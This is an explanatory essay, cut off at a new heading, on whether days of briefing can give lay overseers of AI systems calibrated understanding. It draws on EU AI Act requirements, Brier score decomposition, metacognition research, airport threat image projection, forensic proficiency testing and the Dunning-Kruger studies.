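# How Much Calibrated Understanding Can a Lay Overseer Gain in Days of Briefing?

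## What would a briefed lay overseer be asked to do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. They may check its answers, overrule it, switch it off, or decide in advance what others can use it for. Governments and companies rely on oversight as a safeguard in hiring, lending, education, medicine and border control, where a mistake can deprive somebody of a job or a residence permit.

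Many of the people who end up with the task are recruiters, caseworkers, judges, company directors or citizens picked by lot, not AI specialists. The usual proposal is to give them a briefing, which is a few hours to about two weeks of instruction to prepare them for a decision. A lay overseer is anyone without specialist training in AI whom an institution asks to check, approve or set limits on an AI system. "Lay" refers only to AI, so a cardiologist with no AI training who reviews an AI system's diagnoses is a lay overseer.

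### Three kinds of lay overseer

The reviewer checks a system's outputs one at a time, as when a recruiter looks at each of an AI system's rankings of job applicants before acting on it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux calls such people "first-degree" overseers because they can change a decision before it takes effect. He notes that they range from doctors and judges to workers with light or moderate training, such as the content moderators who look at posts passed on by Meta's automated filters. Reviewers decide many small cases, often under time pressure.

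An approver decides whether a system runs at all. Board members, agency heads and judges do this. Under EU law, for example, police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place need permission from a judge or an independent authority. They must get it before they start, except in an emergency, when they can start first and request it within 24 hours. The judge or authority must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. If permission is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the results. Approvers make a few large decisions, mostly from documents and testimony about the system, and few will ever look through its outputs.

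A lay overseer could also be a citizen on a panel that considers limits on AI. Organisers of a deliberative forum choose people, usually by lot, brief them, let them question experts and ask them to agree on recommendations on which uses of AI are acceptable, who should answer for the harm and what the state should forbid. Such panels normally advise, though some proposals would let a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI.

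These tasks call for different knowledge, so it matters which one a briefing is for. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that considered a platform matching applicants to jobs. The group separated the review of individual matches from the monitoring of the algorithm's overall performance, because some risks, such as discrimination over a long period, arise across many matches. A recruiter could find every match defensible and still miss a pattern that would be obvious in a table of 10,000 matches, though the table wouldn't help the recruiter decide whether a particular applicant deserved an interview.

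Laux also worries about people who hear appeals or review decisions after they are made. An untrained person choosing between the machine's prediction and a human reviewer's may lean towards the machine more heavily than the reviewer did. This is a plausible extrapolation from experiments in which lay people took advice from algorithms and from other people, but none of the participants had an oversight role.

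### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Laux describes it as the first comprehensive law on the risks of AI. It puts duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, and on "deployers", the organisations that use them. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among the high-risk areas. AI built into products such as lifts and toys can also be high-risk.

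Article 14 deals with oversight of these systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must deliver a high-risk system in such a form that the people overseeing it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
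- decide not to use it, or override what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong. The Act names only this error. Laux also cites experiments on the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people preferred human forecasts even after seeing the algorithm forecast better. A briefing that only warns against trusting the machine could lead some overseers to trust it too little.

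The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A deployer with reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must also suspend its use. In practice, somebody senior has to make that decision, quite possibly relying on advice from technical staff whose reasoning they cannot fully check.

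Article 4 is broader. It covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, and concerns the "AI literacy" of staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 4 in 2026. The original version required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported a November 2025 proposal to drop this duty and merely encourage training. The final text keeps a weaker duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual,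 as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) uses the legal term "obligation of means" for this, because the organisation has to make an effort but does not have to achieve a result. On the wording alone, a firm that runs a sensible course has done something towards its duty even if its staff learn nothing, and it has little legal reason to check whether they did.

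The Omnibus did not change the wording of the stricter sentence in Article 26, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms, but it did postpone the date from which it applies. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The literacy duty already applies, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. So for about another year, the literacy article, which requires effort, will be the only one of these three articles that applies.

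Laux, writing about the draft Act in 2023, thought the stricter articles would not settle what an overseer must be able to do. The draft required competent overseers but didn't specify what qualifications or certificates they need, and Laux thought it too much of a stretch to read it as requiring tests of whether oversight works. The final Articles 14 and 26 are open to the same complaint. Laux concedes that the law perhaps could not have been much more specific, because it covers everything from exam grading to border control and no standard for effective oversight existed at the time.

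That leaves whoever checks compliance to decide what counts as proof. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of methods. In the simplest, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI. In the most demanding, researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set time and count how often they catch its bad outputs and overrule them correctly. This second method measures what the law is meant to ensure, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changes. Present practice seems to fall short of even the checklist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*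 describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough evidence of competent oversight.

Training is only part of what makes an overseer effective. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues lists access to relevant knowledge alongside the power to change what the system does, self-control and fitting intentions. A well-briefed recruiter will still catch few errors with forty seconds per file and a manager who dislikes delays.

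### What a few days of briefing looks like

One example of "days of briefing" is the citizens' assembly on AI that EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the programme day by day. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. People with university degrees made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of those willing and able to attend, and 37.5% of those picked.

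The assembly met over two weekends. The organisers used the first day to inform participants and get them working together. Participants talked about their use of AI and agreed on rules for discussion. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, then lectured on the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and open models. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed sovereignty, data security and regulation with the participants, who ended the day by working on the introduction to the assembly's report. The second morning brought more expert presentations with questions. From that afternoon on, the participants mostly deliberated. They had eight clusters of issues by the end of the first weekend, cut these to five on the third day, and approved 20 proposals on the fourth, including a federal AI office and an independent audit body. They also asked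 for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously.

The four days of assembly included perhaps a day and a half of instruction at most, which had to cover the technology, the politics and the law. Discussion can also teach, because people correct one another and having to write a proposal exposes what they have not understood.

The final report includes no test of what participants learned. In the organisers' survey before the assembly, 47% of people rated themselves rather or very familiar with AI. Afterwards, 39 of the 40 participants filled in an exit questionnaire. They rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11 and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4, and on average they said they had come to see AI more favourably, a statistically significant shift. A group that enjoyed four days with a good lecturer but learned little could have given the same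 answers. The neutrality score is the least informative, since newcomers to a subject are badly placed to notice what a speaker left out. The assembly produced the considered proposals it was meant to produce, but it provides almost no evidence about learning.

### Four things a briefing might change

"Learning" from a briefing can mean four different things. An overseer can learn facts about a system. They can come to understand how it works, so that they can predict what it will do in a situation nobody mentioned. They can get better at judging particular cases, and at recognising when their judgement is likely to be wrong.

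An overseer can know that a system makes an error without knowing why. In an invented case, a firm uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and the recruiter who reviews the rankings learns on a two-day course that the system places people with career gaps too low. She would now answer a quiz question about this error correctly, but she may not know why it happens. The developers trained the system on the firm's past hires, few of whom had gaps, and it marks down whatever tends to go with a gap, including part-time years and a late degree. If she doesn't know this, she will not expect the same error with an applicant who took a degree at 35 and never stopped working.

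Suppose the course does explain the mechanism. On Monday she finds an applicant with a three-year gap in 140th place. She knows the rank could be too low, but she can't tell whether it is, because the applicant may be unqualified. Judging that takes knowledge of the job and probably some practice on cases with known answers. Right after the course, she might move up everyone with a gap and make more mistakes than before.

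Now suppose that she does get better, and after the course is right about 70 disputed rankings in 100, up from 60. If her average confidence rises from 65% to 90%, she has a worse sense of the limits of her judgement even though it has improved, because her overconfidence has grown from 5 percentage points to 20.

She lost calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 80%, about 80% prove true. An overseer who can tell which of her judgements are shaky can pass those to somebody else, or ask for more evidence before approving a system, whereas one who feels sure of everything has no reason to do either.

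Article 14 touches on all four of these without separating them. Knowing a system's "capacities and limitations" might mean reciting them or understanding where they come from, and noticing anomalies is a matter of judging cases. Awareness of automation bias is the hardest to pin down. A trainer can explain in a minute that people over-rely on machines, and an auditor can then tick the checklist item that Langer and colleagues describe. But the recruiter needs self-knowledge to notice when she is doing it herself with eighty files still to go, and to test that, someone would have to look at what she did with files where the system was wrong.

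## How can anyone tell whether an overseer's confidence is earned?

Checking the recruiter's confidence requires a record of how sure she was about each file and whether she was right. A log of her overrides might show that she overruled the system on eleven files last month, but not whether she should have, or which of the files she let through had worried her. Weather forecasters have kept both kinds of record for decades, because they state probabilities every day and soon find out what happened. Much of the arithmetic for scoring confidence comes from them.

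### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose that an overseer states a probability that an AI system's output is sound, and that somebody later establishes whether it was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $p_t$ is the probability the overseer gave that output $t$ was sound, and $y_t$ is 1 if it was sound and 0 if it was faulty. Lower is better and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. An overseer who calls a faulty output 60% likely to be sound scores 0.36 on that output, and one who calls it 90% likely scores 0.81. An overseer gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes.

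Two people can get the same Brier score for quite different reasons. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split the score into parts that separate those reasons, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of the result:

$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}$$

To work these out, sort the outputs into groups by the probability that the overseer gave them. Group $k$ has $n_k$ outputs, the overseer gave each of them the probability $P_k$, and a share $f_k$ of them turned out to be sound. Across all the outputs, the sound share is $f$. Then:

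$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - f)^2$$

$$\text{base-rate uncertainty} = f(1-f)$$

Siegert's derivation also gives a more intuitive reading, which starts by replacing each of the overseer's confidence labels, such as "90%", with the share of outputs under that label that were sound. Calibration error is how much this relabelling improves her Brier score. Resolution is how much better the relabelled answers score than quoting the overall share of sound outputs every time. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the outputs, so the overseer can't change it.

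### Three overseers and one AI system

Suppose three overseers each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 80 are sound. Overseer A gives every output a 90% chance of being sound, and overseer B gives every output 80%. Overseer C gives 95% to 60 outputs, of which 57 are sound, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are sound.

| Overseer | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Overconfidence |
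|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.160 | 10 points |
| B | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 0.126 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0 |

Calibration alone doesn't make an overseer useful. B is perfectly calibrated but has not found a single fault, because B gives every output the same 80% confidence. C is equally well calibrated, but 17 of the 20 faulty outputs are in C's doubtful pile of 40, so a second reader who gets that pile will see 17 faults. B would have to pick 40 outputs at random, and the second reader would see about eight.

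Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than poor resolution. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, but it cannot improve resolution. Given enough past cases, A's manager can subtract ten points from every confidence level A states, which makes A's answers as useful as B's. No arithmetic can make B's answers as useful as C's, because they carry no information about which outputs are faulty. A briefing that only teaches people to sound less certain can improve their calibration, but it doesn't help them tell which outputs are faulty.

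The overconfidence score, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers, can miss poor calibration. Suppose an overseer gives 50 outputs a 70% chance of being sound, and 45 are, then gives another 50 a 90% chance, and 35 are. Her average confidence is 80% and 80% of the outputs are sound, so her overconfidence score is zero, even though the outputs she was less sure of were more often sound. A calibration curve would show this. It plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved right on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the rising diagonal, while hers would slope downward. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that people are typically found to be overconfident, which puts their points below the diagonal.

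C's advantage can disappear too, depending on what C is allowed to do with a doubtful output. Even in the doubtful pile, an output is more likely to be sound (0.575) than faulty (0.425). If C must accept or reject each output and goes with the likelier answer, C accepts all 100 and gets 80 right, which is the deferral baseline, the score an overseer would get by always accepting the AI system's answer. C's doubts become useful when there is a second reader, or when missing a fault is more than about 1.35 times as bad as rejecting a sound output (0.575 divided by 0.425). In hiring or medicine a missed fault could easily be that much worse, but somebody has to say so before the test, or nobody can tell whether a rejection was a good one.

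The choice of baseline also needs scrutiny. Siegert argues that a forecaster should be compared with the forecast people would use if hers were unavailable, and that the long-run average is often too weak a baseline. He gives the example of forecasts of European summer temperatures, scored with a relative of the Brier score. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast from the previous year's temperature, so nearly half of their apparent value came from the weaker baseline. If an AI system displays its own confidence next to each output, the fair baseline for C is those displayed probabilities. A flat 80% would be too generous, because C would get credit for answering 95% and 57.5% even if C had merely copied those figures from the display.

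### Knowing when one is wrong

In many jobs the overseer gives a verdict, "sound" or "faulty", and then says how sure she is. Psychologists distinguish a person's general level of confidence from her ability to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Fleming and Lau call the level metacognitive bias and the ability metacognitive sensitivity. A recruiter who is hesitant about all her verdicts, but slightly more hesitant about the mistaken ones, has low confidence and some sensitivity.

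A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve ("type 2" because it concerns judgements about one's own judgements). For each confidence cut-off, such as 80%, the curve plots the share of the overseer's right answers that lie above it against the share of her wrong answers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that she was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, she tends to be no surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. If A, B and C call every output "sound" and give their probabilities as confidence, A and B both get 0.5 and C gets 0.78.

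This measure can mislead anyone evaluating a course, because it goes up when the task gets easier or the person gets better at it, even if her self-knowledge hasn't changed. Fleming and Lau explain why with the extreme case of someone who reaches verdicts by flipping a coin. She is right half the time by luck, and she couldn't identify those verdicts by introspection.

Their preferred measure, meta-d′, deals with this. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone's verdicts separate two kinds of thing, here sound and faulty outputs. A general tendency to answer "sound" does not affect d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as those observed. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind her verdicts, and a ratio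 of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is missing from them. An evaluator can use this ratio to check whether briefed recruiters have become better at knowing when they are wrong, or only better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones.

Asking trainees at the end of a course "How well do you now understand AI, from 1 to 10?" cannot replace any of this. Fleming and Lau show that a single overall rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity. A trainee who gives herself an 8 may tend to rate herself highly, may fail to notice her mistakes, or may be right.

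### Why a short quiz cannot certify anyone

Suppose an overseer gets 80% of the cases in a test right. The 95% margin of error around that figure is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases. With 20 cases the margin is about 17.5 percentage points either way, which takes in people who are much worse than the deferral baseline in the worked example and people who are much better. With 100 cases it is about 8 points, and with 400 about 4.

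A pass mark doesn't solve this problem. If passing requires 16 correct answers out of 20, a candidate who is right 70% of the time in the long run still has nearly a one-in-four chance of passing. If the employer allows three attempts, with new cases each time, her chance of passing at least once is better than even.

An overseer's ability to catch faults is harder to measure, because most outputs have none. Twenty outputs from the system above would contain about four faulty ones. An overseer who catches three of the four might be excellent or mediocre, and the other sixteen outputs only show how often she raises a false alarm.

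Resolution and calibration error need still more cases, because both split the answers into groups. If someone with no ability spreads 20 answers at random over five confidence levels, four to each, some levels will by chance contain more sound outputs than others. On average, this alone produces a resolution of 0.032, almost the same as C's. With 400 answers, the figure falls to 0.0016. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the related point that splitting the score on a sample gives too optimistic a picture of how good the forecasts could become after recalibration.

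Laboratory experiments support this. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, using large datasets from simple two-choice tasks. Rahnev computed each measure separately from each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, then correlated the two results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks people consistently, and 0 would mean that it is noise. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200.

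A hundred cases in one sitting may not be enough, though. Rahnev compared one day's results with another's for the 70 people in his data who came back on several days. Even with 400 trials, the agreement for the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was only 0.42, while the agreement for average confidence was above 0.86 however few trials he used. How well someone's confidence tracks their accuracy is therefore harder to measure than how confident they tend to be, and a certificate based on one afternoon's result could be out of date by the next week.

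An employer can still use a short test to learn whether a course works, even if the test can't show which graduates are good, because luck averages out over many people. Suppose 100 trained and 100 untrained staff each judge 20 cases, drawn separately for each person, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is then about 3 points.

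### A test for a briefing

An agency with 200 caseworkers due for a three-day course on the AI system they will oversee could draw lots, so that 100 take the course before the test and 100 take it afterwards. It needs the waiting group for comparison because people also improve for other reasons, such as practice. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 images with the right answers given, practised again with an AI system's predictions on display, and then judged 120 new images alone. Each of three groups saw the predictions displayed in a different way. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points in all three, so anyone who compared only one group's results before and after could have credited its display with a gain that the other groups also made.

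The same experiment shows why it is useful to report the parts of the Brier score separately, since the overall score alone would not have revealed how the group that saw cautious AI probabilities improved. That group reduced its calibration error from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the error of the other two groups barely changed, but its resolution did not improve demonstrably more than theirs. Much of what these people had learned was apparently to give fewer extreme answers, which is closer to turning A into B than B into C.

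The agency has to test caseworkers on cases that the course did not cover. Some should be new examples of faults that the trainers explained. Others should test understanding by placing the same mechanism in a setting that nobody mentioned, as with the applicant who has a late degree and no career gap. Each caseworker gives a verdict and a probability for every case.

In the test, caseworkers also say which terms on a technical list they could explain to a colleague. Some of the terms, such as "lateral weight folding", are invented, as in psychologists' experiments on overclaiming. If the trained group claims to know more of the invented terms than the waiting group does, the course has made the vocabulary feel familiar without teaching people the limits of their knowledge.

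After the test, the agency places deliberate errors, called seeded faults, among the caseworkers' real files. A caseworker taking a test looks for errors because she knows there are some, but she has less reason to look during ordinary work. The agency should count both the seeded faults she catches and the sound outputs she rejects, since someone who rejects everything catches every fault.

All the results are then compared with the deferral baseline, which is the share of decisions that would be correct if caseworkers accepted every recommendation. Suppose that share is 80%, while the group still waiting for training gets 70% right and the trained group gets 78%. The course taught people something, but the agency would still make fewer mistakes if its caseworkers stopped intervening. Their interventions could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones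 they introduce.

Several months later, everyone takes a fresh version of the test. By then the waiting group will normally have taken the course too, so the agency must either keep some people waiting or compare the trained group with its own earlier results, which is a weaker comparison. People may have forgotten what they learned, but the AI system may also have changed, and those who have worked with it for months without seeing it fail may have become less careful.

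No EU rule requires anything like this. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require randomised trials of whether human oversight works, as part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before they reach the market. Systems that showed biases overseers could not prevent would not be used in their current form. The argument was based partly on the author's own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

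*Human review*, a guidance page from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes a little closer. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to make sure that human review is meaningful, but only as an option to consider. The ICO expects, among other things, adequate training, a manageable caseload and a log of overrides with reasons. An organisation could have all of these without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.

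### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have been seeding faults for years. Real bombs hardly ever turn up in hand luggage, so a screener could work a whole career without anyone learning whether she would spot one. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, she learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, she looks at the bag again without it. The airport records the share of fictional threats she catches. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must take extra training.

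This is far more evidence than a quiz could provide, but only just enough to judge an individual screener. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from skill rather than luck. A common minimum is 0.7, but for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the paper recommends at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. On average, reliability reached 0.7 after a screener had seen 125 fictional threats, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

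The scores did predict how well screeners found real prohibited items. Auditors had tried to get such items past them in almost 1,200 covert tests, and the screeners found 79%. A screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. These data come from one airport, and Buser and colleagues mention earlier research that found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Still, few other methods of testing human vigilance have been checked this way.

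The method also became worse at distinguishing between screeners over the four years, because their scores bunched together near the top as the average hit rate rose to around 90%. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when no screener saw the 728 images needed for 0.9. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had simply become familiar with the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them in a year.

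Some of the images are also unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of them. After a correction for the number of missed threats in the sample, 34% showed either a visible artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a scenario that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. A screener who learns to look for artefacts will score well but may be worse at finding real bombs.

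An agency that seeds faults among AI outputs would face the same difficulty. An error that a manager makes by hand, such as swapping two applicants in a ranking, may not resemble any the system would make. Real past errors found through slow, careful review are better material, but the agency needs a steady supply of them. It also needs an equivalent of the second look at the bag, because a seeded fault that the recruiter misses could otherwise keep a real applicant from getting an interview.

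### What forensic laboratories learned about easy tests

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, and their experience mostly shows how such tests can mislead. The usual test comes from an outside vendor, and the examiners know it is a test. *Blind testing in firearms* lists the drawbacks: the packaging and paperwork differ from those of a real case, examiners may behave differently when they know they are being checked, and the test may overstate their accuracy.

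The tests may also be too easy. In 2018 three lawyers from the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, with no formal training in comparing fingerprints, took proficiency tests meant for fingerprint examiners. *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* (Max, Cavise and Gutierrez, 2019) reports that together they gave the consensus answer in 33 of 36 comparisons and made no false matches. Defence lawyers have an interest in this result, and three people are a tiny sample, but even a few amateurs are enough to show that passing a test is weak evidence of expertise. Examiners regularly cite these tests in court as proof of their competence.

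The tests still have some value. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that the prints were of high quality and that test takers thought the test relatively easy, yet it separated experienced from inexperienced examiners. An easy test can identify people who are far below the required skill. Finer distinctions require cases hard enough that competent people get some of them wrong, as a US Department of Justice document on forensic testing argues: if laboratories always get the answers right, nobody learns where the method fails.

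The Houston Forensic Science Center has gone further. Because a 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests, its staff studied how real evidence reaches each section of the laboratory and then began submitting made-up cases that looked the same. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme, which covers drugs, firearms, fingerprints and several other fields and runs alongside the ordinary annual tests. A blind case passes through the whole laboratory, so it can reveal mistakes in paperwork or handling as well as in the examiner's judgement. Similarly, a seeded fault might show that a recruiter reported an error and her manager did nothing.

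The Cook County lawyers also suggest an easy check that any agency could copy, which is to give the overseers' test to people who haven't been briefed. If those people also pass, the certificate doesn't show that the briefing taught the overseers anything.

### Cases with no answer key

All these methods assume that somebody knows which outputs are faulty. A fictional gun is clearly a gun, but it is much less clear what counts as a fault in a ranking of job applicants. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same ranking is unfair. They also worry that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can be called compliant afterwards.

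An approver's confidence is harder to check. It may take years to learn whether a police force should have used live facial recognition at a particular station, or whether a company should have released a powerful new model. If the approver refuses, we may never learn, because nobody sees what would have happened. Approvers also make too few of these decisions. At five a year, an approver would need 80 years to reach 400. When a citizens' panel decides what the state should forbid, part of its answer is a value judgement, which can't be scored as right or wrong. An organiser can test only the factual beliefs behind it, for instance by checking whether the members can predict what a system will do.

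A partial solution is to test lay people on questions that only experts can settle. The organiser picks cases on which specialists agree after careful work, withholds their answer, and gives the overseer the same documents, tools and time she would have in her job. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how a weaker judge can check a more capable AI system, run experiments of this kind with AI answers. For an approver, the cases could be past systems whose later record the organiser knows but she does not.

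An overseer's performance on questions that experts can settle may not predict her performance on the ones that matter, which nobody can check. Experts can settle a question partly because errors in the answer leave traces that somebody can find, and the AI system's developers could have found and removed many of those errors too. The errors that remain on questions nobody can check may be of a different kind. So if an overseer cannot spot faults that experts agree on, that is a strong reason not to rely on her for questions experts can't settle, but spotting them is a much weaker reason to rely on her there.

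The organiser can strengthen it somewhat by sorting the questions by how long experts take to answer them. Suppose that when the overseer says 80%, she is right 80% of the time on questions that a specialist can answer in ten minutes, 65% of the time on those that take a specialist a day, and 50% of the time on those that take a panel a week. Her 80% should then count for very little on a question that the panel could not answer at all.

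## Does the Dunning-Kruger effect describe people who have just been briefed?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is popularly taken to mean that people who know a little about a subject are the most confident, but the original research was about something else, and psychologists disagree about what explains its results. If the popular version were right, a few days of briefing would be about the worst preparation an overseer could have, because it would make her confident without making her competent.

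### The four studies of 1999

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave Cornell University undergraduates a test and asked how well they thought they had done. In the humour study, students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other studies used 20 logic questions, 20 grammar questions or ten card puzzles. Students estimated their percentile rank among their fellow students, where 50 is average and 99 is the top. The researchers then divided the students into quarters by test score.

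| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's actual percentile | Bottom quarter's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 |

(The humour estimate is for general ability, and the others are for rank on the test.) Students in the top quarter underestimated themselves. In grammar, they ranked at the 89th percentile but guessed the 70th.

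Kruger and Dunning explained the effect by arguing that unskilled people carry a "dual burden", in that they make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to spot them. For example, recognizing that a sentence is ungrammatical takes much the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

Several weeks after the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning asked students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters to grade five classmates' tests. The correlation between the grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top quarter and 0.37 for the bottom. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs, even though they had just read better answers. Only 36 students took part, but the grading result may matter most for oversight, because an overseer judges someone else's answers.

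### What a ten-minute lesson changed

In the card-puzzle study, Kruger and Dunning also taught some of the students how to solve the puzzles. Each puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The student must say which cards need to be turned over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. The bottom quarter of students solved 0.3 puzzles out of ten on average and thought they had solved 5.5.

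A random half of the 140 students then spent about ten minutes on a written lesson in testing such rules, while the rest did an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong and rated themselves again. Among the 19 bottom-quarter students who had the lesson, the average estimate of puzzles solved fell from 5.3 to 1.0, and the average estimate of their rank fell from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The 18 bottom-quarter students who did not have the lesson still placed themselves at about the 55th percentile on average, and their average estimate of puzzles solved rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

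Because the lesson was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a very short lesson can make overconfident people less confident. The popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts roughly the opposite.

This experiment is weaker evidence about briefed overseers, because the students only re-rated a test they had taken before the lesson. They could recognise their old mistakes, but they never took a new test that would show whether they could tell which problems were still beyond them. The same trick also solves all the puzzles, so a student who learned it could see at once that nearly all her answers were wrong. No single trick would show a recruiter all her mistakes about job applicants in ten minutes.

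The study's measure of self-knowledge is doubtful too. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. Kruger and Dunning took this as a gain in metacognitive skill. But if a student got every puzzle wrong, the number she marks correctly is ten minus the number she believes she solved. For this group, the measure is therefore almost the same as the overestimate it is supposed to explain. Fleming and Lau's measures of sensitivity work only for people who have some right answers and some wrong ones.

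### How the pattern can arise without special blindness

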